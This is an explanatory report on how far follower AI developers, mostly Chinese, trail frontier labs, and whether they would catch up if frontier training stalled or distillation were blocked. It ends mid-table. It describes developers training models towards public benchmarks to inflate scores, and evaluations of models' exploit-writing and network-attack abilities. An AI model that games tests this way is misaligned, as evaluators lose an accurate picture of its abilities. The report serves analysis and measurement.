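# Would follower AI developers catch up or fall behind if frontier training stalled or access to frontier models were cut?

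## Followers, teachers and the two scenarios

A small group of companies, called frontier developers or leaders, has artificial intelligence models at or near the highest measured capability. A larger group, called followers, consists of developers whose best models match what the leaders had some months earlier. Followers do a great deal of their own research, but they also learn from the leaders. Sometimes they do this very directly, by sending questions to a leader's model and training their own model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

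Because of this dependence, nobody can be sure how followers would fare if the leaders changed course. If the leaders stopped improving, followers might catch up. If the leaders kept improving but withheld their models' answers, followers might fall further behind, or might manage without a teacher. The outcome depends largely on how much of a follower's progress comes from its teachers and how far it could get without them.

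### Leaders and followers at the end of 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, it scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, and replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top. OpenAI released two models on 17 November. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. Google added Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon to its Gemini 4 family between 10 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

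Meta is harder to classify. Arena is a website where users vote between anonymous answers. In the last week of November, Meta's Muse Wonder had the same score there as Google's Neon, just below the top two, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena votes record what users like, so they are a loose guide to how well a model handles hard tasks. On Arena's separate list for building web pages, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 came 29th, behind several Chinese models, so a follower need not be Chinese.

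Most of them are, however:

- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and has since added Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.AI, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It released GLM-5.4 in late November. Its much larger successor, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.
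- DeepSeek's recent models include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.
- Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November.
- MiniMax, Tencent (with Hy4) and Xiaomi (with MiMo V2.6 Flash) also belong here.

Many of these developers release at least some open-weight models, meaning that they publish the weights, or trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Followers and open-weight developers overlap heavily but are not the same group. Alibaba, for example, keeps Qwen4-Max closed and offers it only through its paid service.

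Followers usually have far less compute, meaning chips and computing time for experiments, training and serving users. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower can invent more efficient methods than the leaders have, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI thinks only original invention could put a follower ahead of the leaders, while copying and distillation mainly bring it closer.

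Diffusion is everything a follower gains from the leaders' work, including teacher outputs, published methods, staff who change employers, and the mere knowledge that something can be done. That knowledge is easy to underrate. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other developers had their own reasoning models within months.

### How developers build a model, and where a teacher comes in

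A language model produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts.

In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The model gets most of its knowledge and general ability this way, and the process takes a very large amount of compute. A teacher can help by filtering documents or rewriting bad ones as clear explanations, but pre-training needs too much text for a follower to buy most of it as answers from a rival's model.

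Mid-training continues the same training on a smaller and better mixture of data, rich in mathematics, code, long documents and solved problems. Some developers treat it as the last part of pre-training. Text from a teacher can make up a much larger share of this mixture than of the pre-training data, because a strong model can write solved problems on subjects where the web has few.

Supervised fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it on prompts paired with good responses. A teacher can supply nearly all of the responses. Fine-tuning uses much less data than pre-training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open research model, held about 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

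In reinforcement learning (RL) the model tries tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes what scored well more likely. The checker may be a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or one that runs tests on a piece of code. In its simplest form the update is an average, over attempts that the model itself produced, of

(score of the attempt − typical score) × (the change in parameters that makes the attempt more likely).

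In RL, the attempts have to come from the model being trained. A teacher's attempt at the same task consists largely of steps the student would seldom take, so its score reveals little about which of the student's own habits to strengthen. Producing the attempts also takes most of the compute in RL, as Interconnects points out, and a follower cannot avoid using that compute by buying a teacher's answers.

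A teacher can still support a student's RL by writing tasks and tests, marking attempts, and providing cold-start data, the worked examples that give the student enough skill for RL to begin. Without that skill, a student may fail every attempt at a task. Each score then equals the typical score, so the first bracket in the formula is zero and the student learns nothing from the task, however many attempts it makes.

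Fine-tuning and RL together make up post-training. A developer can put out several releases from one pre-trained base by redoing only the post-training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says he expects measures against distillation to affect these intermediate releases sooner, and limits on computing power to affect the large pre-training runs that new flagships need.

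### Forms of distillation

Distillation had a narrower meaning in 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used the word for training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. If a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. The student trains on all of these numbers, which carry more information than the one correct word. A follower that rents a closed model through its API, the interface through which programs send prompts and receive replies, does not get the probabilities this requires. It can only train on the teacher's text as if a person had written it. The preferred term for this in Interconnects is synthetic data, but most people now call it distillation, and the broad sense is more useful here. It covers several practices that differ in what the student gets and in how easily a leader can prevent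 them.

The simplest method is to train the student on the teacher's final answers. The student learns facts, format and tone from questions paired with the teacher's replies. But the reply to a hard problem may be a single number, without the reasoning that led to it.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. It shows how the teacher reached the answer, so a student can imitate how the teacher splits up a problem, checks a step or drops a bad idea. Many providers therefore hide the trace or show only a summary. Google used to display Gemini's traces but stopped, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects.

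Models that act as agents produce records of tool use as they search the web, edit files, run programs, read error messages and try again. A follower can train on the whole sequence of actions and results. These records are harder to hide than reasoning, because when a customer's own computer runs the model's commands, the provider has to send those commands to the customer.

On-policy distillation starts from the student's side. The student writes an attempt, and for every token in it the teacher computes how probable it would have found that token at that point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In symbols, for attempts y that the student S has written, training reduces the average of

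Σₜ [log S(yₜ) − log T(yₜ)],

where S(yₜ) and T(yₜ) are the probabilities that student and teacher give to the token at position t, in view of everything before it. The student gets corrections in exactly the situations it gets itself into, including those that follow its own mistakes, which a polished answer from the teacher would never contain. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote. In practice the teacher is therefore an open-weight model or a bigger model of the developer's own, and closing off a rival's API would take little away from it.

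A teacher can also grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria, and the marks are used as the scores in RL. This suits tasks such as essay writing, where no program can check the result. Anthropic's allegations against DeepSeek of unauthorised distillation include using Claude for grading, though Interconnects doubts that DeepSeek could have run live RL through access spread over so many accounts. A follower can avoid needing a live connection by collecting marks in advance and training its own grader on them.

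### Lag, score gap and catch-up time

A follower can be "behind" in different senses. The lag is how many months ago the leaders first reached the follower's current level. The score gap is the difference in benchmark points between the best leader and the best follower on the same day. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today.

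An invented example shows how they differ. A leader scores 100 points on some test in month 0, and its progress then speeds up. A follower reaches each of the leader's scores six months after the leader does. In month 18 the leader stops.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 110 | 100 | 10 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 130 | 110 | 20 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 170 | 130 | 40 points | 6 months |
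| 24 | 170 | 170 | 0 points | 6 months |

Up to month 18, the lag stays constant but the score gap doubles every six months. If L(t) is the leader's score in month t and the follower trails by ℓ months, the score gap is L(t) − L(t − ℓ), which is what the leader gained in the last ℓ months. When the leader speeds up, the score gap widens even if the follower stays ℓ months behind.

The catch-up time in the last row is a forecast, unlike the lag and score gap, which are measured. It equals the lag only if the follower keeps retracing the leader's path at the leader's old speed. The follower gained 20 points in the six months before month 18, and at that pace it would need twelve months to close a 40-point gap. If much of that gain came from a teacher's outputs, the pace could change once the teacher stopped improving.

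The lag is also a worse guide than the score gap during a stall. In month 24 both models score 170 points, but the leader first reached that score six months earlier, so by definition the lag is still six months, and it grows with every further month in which neither improves.

The measured gap between the best open-weight model and the top model depends on the test. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reported that it grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 with more private questions and more weight on practical agent tasks. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag also vary, from about three to seven months in the studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

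### The two scenarios

In a stall, the leaders' best models stop improving for a period, whatever the cause, while followers keep developing theirs. The question is whether the score gap closes and how long that takes. The leaders' best models include those they have not released. If a leader stops publishing but keeps improving a model in private, the public rankings look like a stall, but the leader is still advancing and followers can't see its progress.

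What followers can do during a stall depends on its cause. If leaders pause by choice, for instance over safety, followers could keep going, catch up and overtake them. If leaders run short of money or compute, followers might escape the shortage, or might suffer more from it if investors pulled out of the whole industry. If current methods reach a technical limit, followers would eventually reach it too. They could then catch up but not overtake using the same methods, and their progress would probably slow as they approached the limit.

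In the access-cut scenario, followers can no longer obtain enough output from new frontier models to be useful for training, while the leaders keep improving. The question is whether followers' lag and score gap grow. Followers would keep the outputs they had already collected and could still use open-weight models as teachers. Published methods and staff who change jobs would also continue to spread knowledge, unless the leaders closed those channels too.

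A cut may be partial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model at two levels of access. Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, is open to all users, and Mythos is for organisations Anthropic has approved. A follower without approval can still ask Fable ordinary coding questions. A cut is also partial when only some leaders block followers. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting.

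Access would be cut completely only if every leader restricted it effectively. Epoch AI notes that leaders could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Interconnects says that fully blocking distillation is almost impossible while the best models are sold through an API, and expects no leader to give up that business soon.

Losing access to frontier models is different from losing computing power, but both can happen at the same time. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic were already strengthening their defences against distillation when it took effect.

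Stalls and access cuts can also coincide, which gives four combinations:

| | Followers can get new outputs | Access cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders improving** | The target moves, and so does the teacher. This was broadly the position until late 2026. | The target moves, but followers have only older teachers. |
| **Leaders stalled** | The target stands still, and followers can train on its outputs. | The target stands still, and followers approach it with old data, open-weight teachers and their own RL. |

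The timing of a cut matters most in the bottom right-hand case. During a stall the leaders have no newer models to withhold, so a cut hurts followers only if it covers the models the leaders had when they stopped. If followers have already spent months collecting outputs from those models, a cut hurts them less than one that began on the day of release.

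## How far behind followers are

Most measurements from 2026 put the best followers between three and ten months behind the leaders. The estimates vary partly because some researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones and others compare Chinese models with American ones, but the choice of test affects the estimates even more.

### The main measurements

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it used to compare open-weight models with closed ones in October 2025 and May 2026. It built a separate index for cybersecurity from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, October 2026) uses the cyber index to compare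 Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with closed models.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives AISI's results from July 2026.

Two other analyses use public scores or common benchmarks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) took the Artificial Analysis scores of 324 open-weight models, kept the 23 that beat every earlier one, and looked up when a closed model first scored as high as each. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading model of each.

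Artificial Analysis publishes scores but not lags. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the scores from late November 2026.

| Measured by | Date | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 3 months, about 7 points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The same, from January 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
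| Threshold timing (explained below) | 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| CAISI, at second hand | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model with an equal Artificial Analysis score | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tests | 4–7 months |
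| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time open models took to match Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65 and 47, a gap of 18 points |

The CAISI figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from the title of an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, where a commenter linked to a CAISI evaluation from May 2026. CAISI's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, are more reliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. In the post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most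 cyber-capable open-weight model.

AISI's range of four to seven months covers two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could do to ones that call for ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

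AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks. Followers therefore seem to be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

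Epoch AI's estimate of an average four-month lag may be too short, judging by the scores published with it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 when it came out in January, nearly six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150. Epoch AI may treat two models as level when their scores are merely close, which would shorten its average. The scores are also uncertain. The plausible range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest-scoring closed model at the time, which starts at 155.8.

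### How to time a threshold

The threshold analysis gives the longest lags in the table. It covers eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and nine public ones. The method is simple:

1. Choose a benchmark and mark thresholds on it, usually every 5 percentage points.
2. When a closed model first passes a threshold, start a clock.
3. When an open-weight model first passes the same threshold, stop the clock. The time that has gone by is the lag.
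4. Assign that lag to the release date of the open-weight model.
5. Drop the threshold if a model that nobody ran on this benchmark would probably have passed it first. If the same two models start and stop several clocks on one benchmark, count them only once.
6. Repeat this for every benchmark and draw a smoothed trend through the results.

OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 show how the lag is measured. Suppose that no model had scored above 40% on some benchmark until OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and that no open-weight model did so until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. (The 40% is invented, but the dates are real.) The lag would be 130 days, or 4.3 months, and would be recorded under January 2025. If both models also passed 45%, the pair would still count only once. If a closed model had passed 60% by then and R1 had not, the results would leave out the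 lag at 60% until an open-weight model passed that score.

The analysis collected about 110 lags this way. On private benchmarks, the best open-weight models of 2026 performed like the best closed models of 8 to 10 months earlier. On public benchmarks, the lag was 4 to 6 months. The trend lines for both lags were lowest around the release of R1 and have risen since.

Step 5 involves a lot of judgement, most of it made by Claude Opus 4.7. The human researchers sometimes overruled it, always to keep a data point it would have dropped. Some of the older scores also came from the developers themselves.

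SemiAnalysis dated the same catch-up later. It averaged several benchmarks into one score, on which R1 was 12.1 points behind at the start of what it calls the reasoning era. Cloutier and colleagues count this gap as closed only in May 2025, when DeepSeek released an improved R1, 8.5 months after o1-preview. Both figures are defensible because R1 passed several of the same thresholds as o1-preview after 4.3 months, but DeepSeek took about twice as long to make a model that was as good on average.

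### Why the figures differ

#### Training towards public tests

A developer can train on a public benchmark's questions by accident, if it fails to filter them out of its web data, or on purpose. Cloutier and colleagues say developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building many RL tasks that closely resemble the test. If followers do this more than leaders, public tests will make them look closer to the leaders than they are, which would explain why the lag on private tests is almost twice as long.

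Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined score, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, would mean that it had caught up with the American frontier, but scaling01 rejected that conclusion in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

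The commenter who linked to CAISI's evaluation thought DeepSeek had probably tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks, but also offered a less charitable reading, that the US government had found American models to be best on tests that only the US government can run.

Self-reported scores probably distort the gap only slightly. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, but this difference did not vary significantly between American and Chinese developers.

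#### Hosting by third parties

Owners of private tests often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions. Epoch AI does this for its FrontierMath benchmark, as does METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Hosting companies sometimes set a model up badly, and the drop in quality can be hard to spot. This would make followers look worse, especially on private tests, so it could explain some of why they do worse on private tests than on public ones, which people usually attribute to training on the public tests. AISI also used outside hosts for the open-weight models. It thinks it slightly underestimated the models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

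Some private tests are also less private for the leaders. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and the ARC Prize Foundation has to send its puzzles to the leaders' servers to test their models. If this raised the leaders' scores, the lag would be measured from too early a date and look longer than it is.

#### Luck in passing a threshold first

Test scores vary by a few points from run to run, and the first model to pass a threshold has often been lucky. If ten closed models would each score 38% on average, one of them might well pass a 40% threshold by chance. If the benchmark includes only two open-weight models of the same ability, it is less likely that either will pass. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open-weight ones, so this bias tends to lengthen the measured lag.

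#### Looking backwards or forwards

The threshold method measures how long ago the best closed models reached the ability that the best open-weight model has today. Most people would like to know how long followers will take to reach the leaders' current level, but nobody can measure that until the followers get there. The measured lag therefore won't reflect a leap by the leaders until a follower reaches the new level.

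The lag at a single threshold can also make an individual model look worse than it is. Kimi K2.5 has a lag of ten months at one threshold because no open-weight model tested earlier had passed it, but the model was less than ten months behind overall. A strong new model often passes several thresholds at once. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had officially scored 40% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026, it would have passed thresholds that frontier models first passed in November 2025, along with some they had passed months earlier.

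#### Models the leaders have not released

All these methods count from the day a model came out. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who estimate a 114-day delay for Claude Fable 5. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. To allow for this, it adds two months to the measured lag, a figure that is the author's personal estimate. The correction makes the lag longer but does not necessarily change the trend, because leaders have held models back since at least 2023.

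#### Chinese or open-weight

Since 2023, Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, according to Epoch AI. Its averages for open-weight models are much shorter. A likely reason is that the best open-weight models were not Chinese at first. Restricting the threshold analysis to Chinese models made the lag much longer before July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but barely changed it afterwards. Some recent estimates for Chinese models are still higher than the open-weight averages. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

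### The trend since 2023

In mid-2023 the best open-weight model, Meta's Llama 2, scored 39.9 on SemiAnalysis's combined measure for that era, far behind the 75.7 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, with Llama 3.1. By December DeepSeek V3 was almost level with GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5, after a period in which leading developers had mostly made GPT-4-class models cheaper and faster.

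But in yaroslavvb's data, DeepSeek V3 has the longest lag, 9.8 months. SemiAnalysis used the tests of the time, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, on which V3 and GPT-4o both scored close to the maximum. The Artificial Analysis index uses much harder tests, on which V3 only equalled Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. Old models score so low on these tests that their order is partly noise, so the 9.8-month lag may be exaggerated.

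R1 followed within weeks and shortened the lag. The studies disagree about what happened after that. In the threshold analysis, the lag grows from January 2025 on both private and public tests. In yaroslavvb's data it shrinks, to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues also think followers are getting faster, with open models taking half as long to catch up in each new era. The last two eras roughly fit, at 8.5 months and then 4.8, but GPT-5.2 went unmatched for six months. Three eras are also very few for projecting a trend.

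The rise in Epoch AI's average lag from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the two averages cover very different periods. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares a few months of 2026 with the period from January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI also revises old scores when it updates the index. OpenAI's o3, for example, had 144.2 points in the October 2025 edition and 147.3 in May 2026, so a one-point difference between the two gaps means little.

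AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had shrunk from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the score gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

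So there was no general widening up to the summer of 2026. The evidence from the autumn points more towards one:

- In September Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly. The best scores on this test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.
- In October GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, towards the upper end of the range AISI had found in July. The tests differ, so this is not proof that the lag grew.
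- By late November the best open-weight model was 18 points behind the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 12 just after the October rebuild. If both figures use the rebuilt index, the extra 6 points are a real change.

Cyber results reflect an unusual leap by the leaders. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index when it appeared in spring 2026. AISI had warned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar leaps. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues wrote that the open model GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. They did not say that the two models were equally good, and Anthropic has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of a competitor's open model.

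The leading models' general ability also rose quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI, above the trend for earlier reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159 in April, so the leaders gained about 15 points in under seven months. The previous 9 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, had taken eight and a half months. These scores come from different editions of the index and are only roughly comparable. Faster progress widens the score gap even when the lag stays constant, so the 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index is not proof of a longer lag.

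Some of the autumn evidence does not show a growing gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, and its figure predates the leaders' November releases. The testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED article. The gap was larger in the harder network, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

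Comparisons made on a single day also depend on the timing of releases, because the gap is usually widest just after a leader releases a model. SemiAnalysis calculated in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had been releasing one every 51 days on average. By late November, all three leaders had just released new models while GLM-5.5 was still delayed, so the score gap between leaders and followers had very probably widened. It is unclear whether the lag had grown too, because the latest measurements of it are from October.

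### The nine-month estimate

On 27 November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind the frontier. The article cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and argues that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could increase the gap to nine months. The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast rather than a measurement, and the article gives no source or method for it.

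Epoch AI's finding of a 6-to-7-month gap covered only cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of half a year earlier. The article also misdescribes this gap as the difference in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

A nine-month lag is still plausible. The threshold analysis found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests in the first half of 2026. ChinaTalk estimates about nine months, adding two months for unreleased models to Epoch AI's average of seven for Chinese models. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the US was six to nine months ahead.

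None of these estimates measures the effect of the November chip rule or the new defences against distillation, and the threshold analysis predates both. The difference between Mozilla's three to six months and the nine-month estimate therefore doesn't show how far the restrictions have set followers back. Measuring that would require repeating one of the tests, with the same method, on models that followers trained after the restrictions began.

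## The case that followers catch up when the frontier stops

If the leaders stopped improving, followers would have a fixed target. They could copy methods that had already worked, keep training on answers from the leaders' models, and add compute every month. People who expect followers to catch up think these advantages would close the gap, perhaps within a year or so.

### Who makes the argument

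Most people who make this case are Americans arguing against a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the rate of advance for safety reasons. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, answered that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Trump also opposes a slowdown, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei himself thinks that slowing down too much could let China close the gap, and he does not propose to stop training models.

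The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports a slowdown, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the US leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

Smaller developers make almost the opposite complaint. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects an industry-wide freeze to hand the market to whoever has the strongest model on the day it begins, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also thinks a coordinated slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage. These complaints are compatible with Johnson's because a freeze at the frontier helps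 followers only if they can keep improving their own models. Bellamy and Frosst are worried about a freeze that would bind their own companies, while Johnson is worried about one that would not bind Chinese companies.

### Copying what already exists

A follower can gain a lot from knowing that something is possible, even if it knows little about how the leader did it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister, who in 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. Other runners soon did it too. Similarly, once one AI developer has a breakthrough, others know it can be done and put their effort into repeating it.

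One example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Seven months after it appeared, a small academic team had a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture, its training objective or the techniques that made training work. DeepMind published those details in July 2021, the same day RoseTTAFold came out.

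RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, however. On the tests from the competition that had made AlphaFold 2 famous, it scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute. Working from the outline alone, the team therefore reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months, but the remaining ten points depended at least partly on details it did not have.

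Reasoning models spread faster, and some developers that followed OpenAI's o1 used far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true delays were longer than the announcement dates suggest.

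Despite these examples, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. One reason it gives is that even a follower that understood a new model on the day of release would still have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leaders would be further ahead by then. That reason would not apply if the leaders had stopped.

MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the compute that research requires. They would still need that compute during a stall.

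Growing compute would help followers more if the frontier stopped moving. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and doubles it every six months, it needs about 20 months to reach the amount the leader had when it stopped. Epoch AI thinks that training on a leader's outputs can shrink a tenfold compute gap several-fold. If this cut the compute a follower needs to a third, the wait would fall to about 10 months. These estimates are rough because the tenfold gap is in total spending, not in the compute behind any one model, and because new American chip rules may stop Chinese followers from doubling their compute that quickly.

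### Gan's model of a halted leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has turned the argument into a mathematical model. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University who wanted to know how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. To answer that, he needed to work out how quickly a follower would reach a leader that had stopped. His equation is

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level).

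The first term is what the follower would achieve without any help. It grows because the follower's compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so quadrupling the follower's compute each year doubles its research capacity.

The second term is diffusion, which Gan describes as the transfer of knowledge developed at the frontier, without separating teacher outputs from published methods or staff who change jobs. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, and Gan sets δ at 0.106. When the follower is level with the leader, the term is zero because it has nothing left to learn from the leader.

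Levels run from 0, for a model that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower at −0.058, the leader's level six months earlier. The starting point is therefore some way in the future, when AI already does much of the work of AI research.

#### Calibration

Gan took two figures from the AI Futures Project, a lag of six months (the middle of its four-to-eight-month range) and a catch-up time of 12 months if the leader halts. He also assumed that the follower is keeping pace at the start, moving at the speed the leader had six months earlier. He then found the values of δ and the follower's own research speed that satisfy all three conditions. With those values, 81% of the follower's progress on the day the leader stops comes from diffusion and 19% from its own research.

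#### Month by month

The table shows the case where the leader stops, calculated from Gan's equation and values. The gap is set at 100 points on the day the leader stops to make the numbers easier to read.

| Month | Gap left | Own research, points per month | Diffusion, points per month | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
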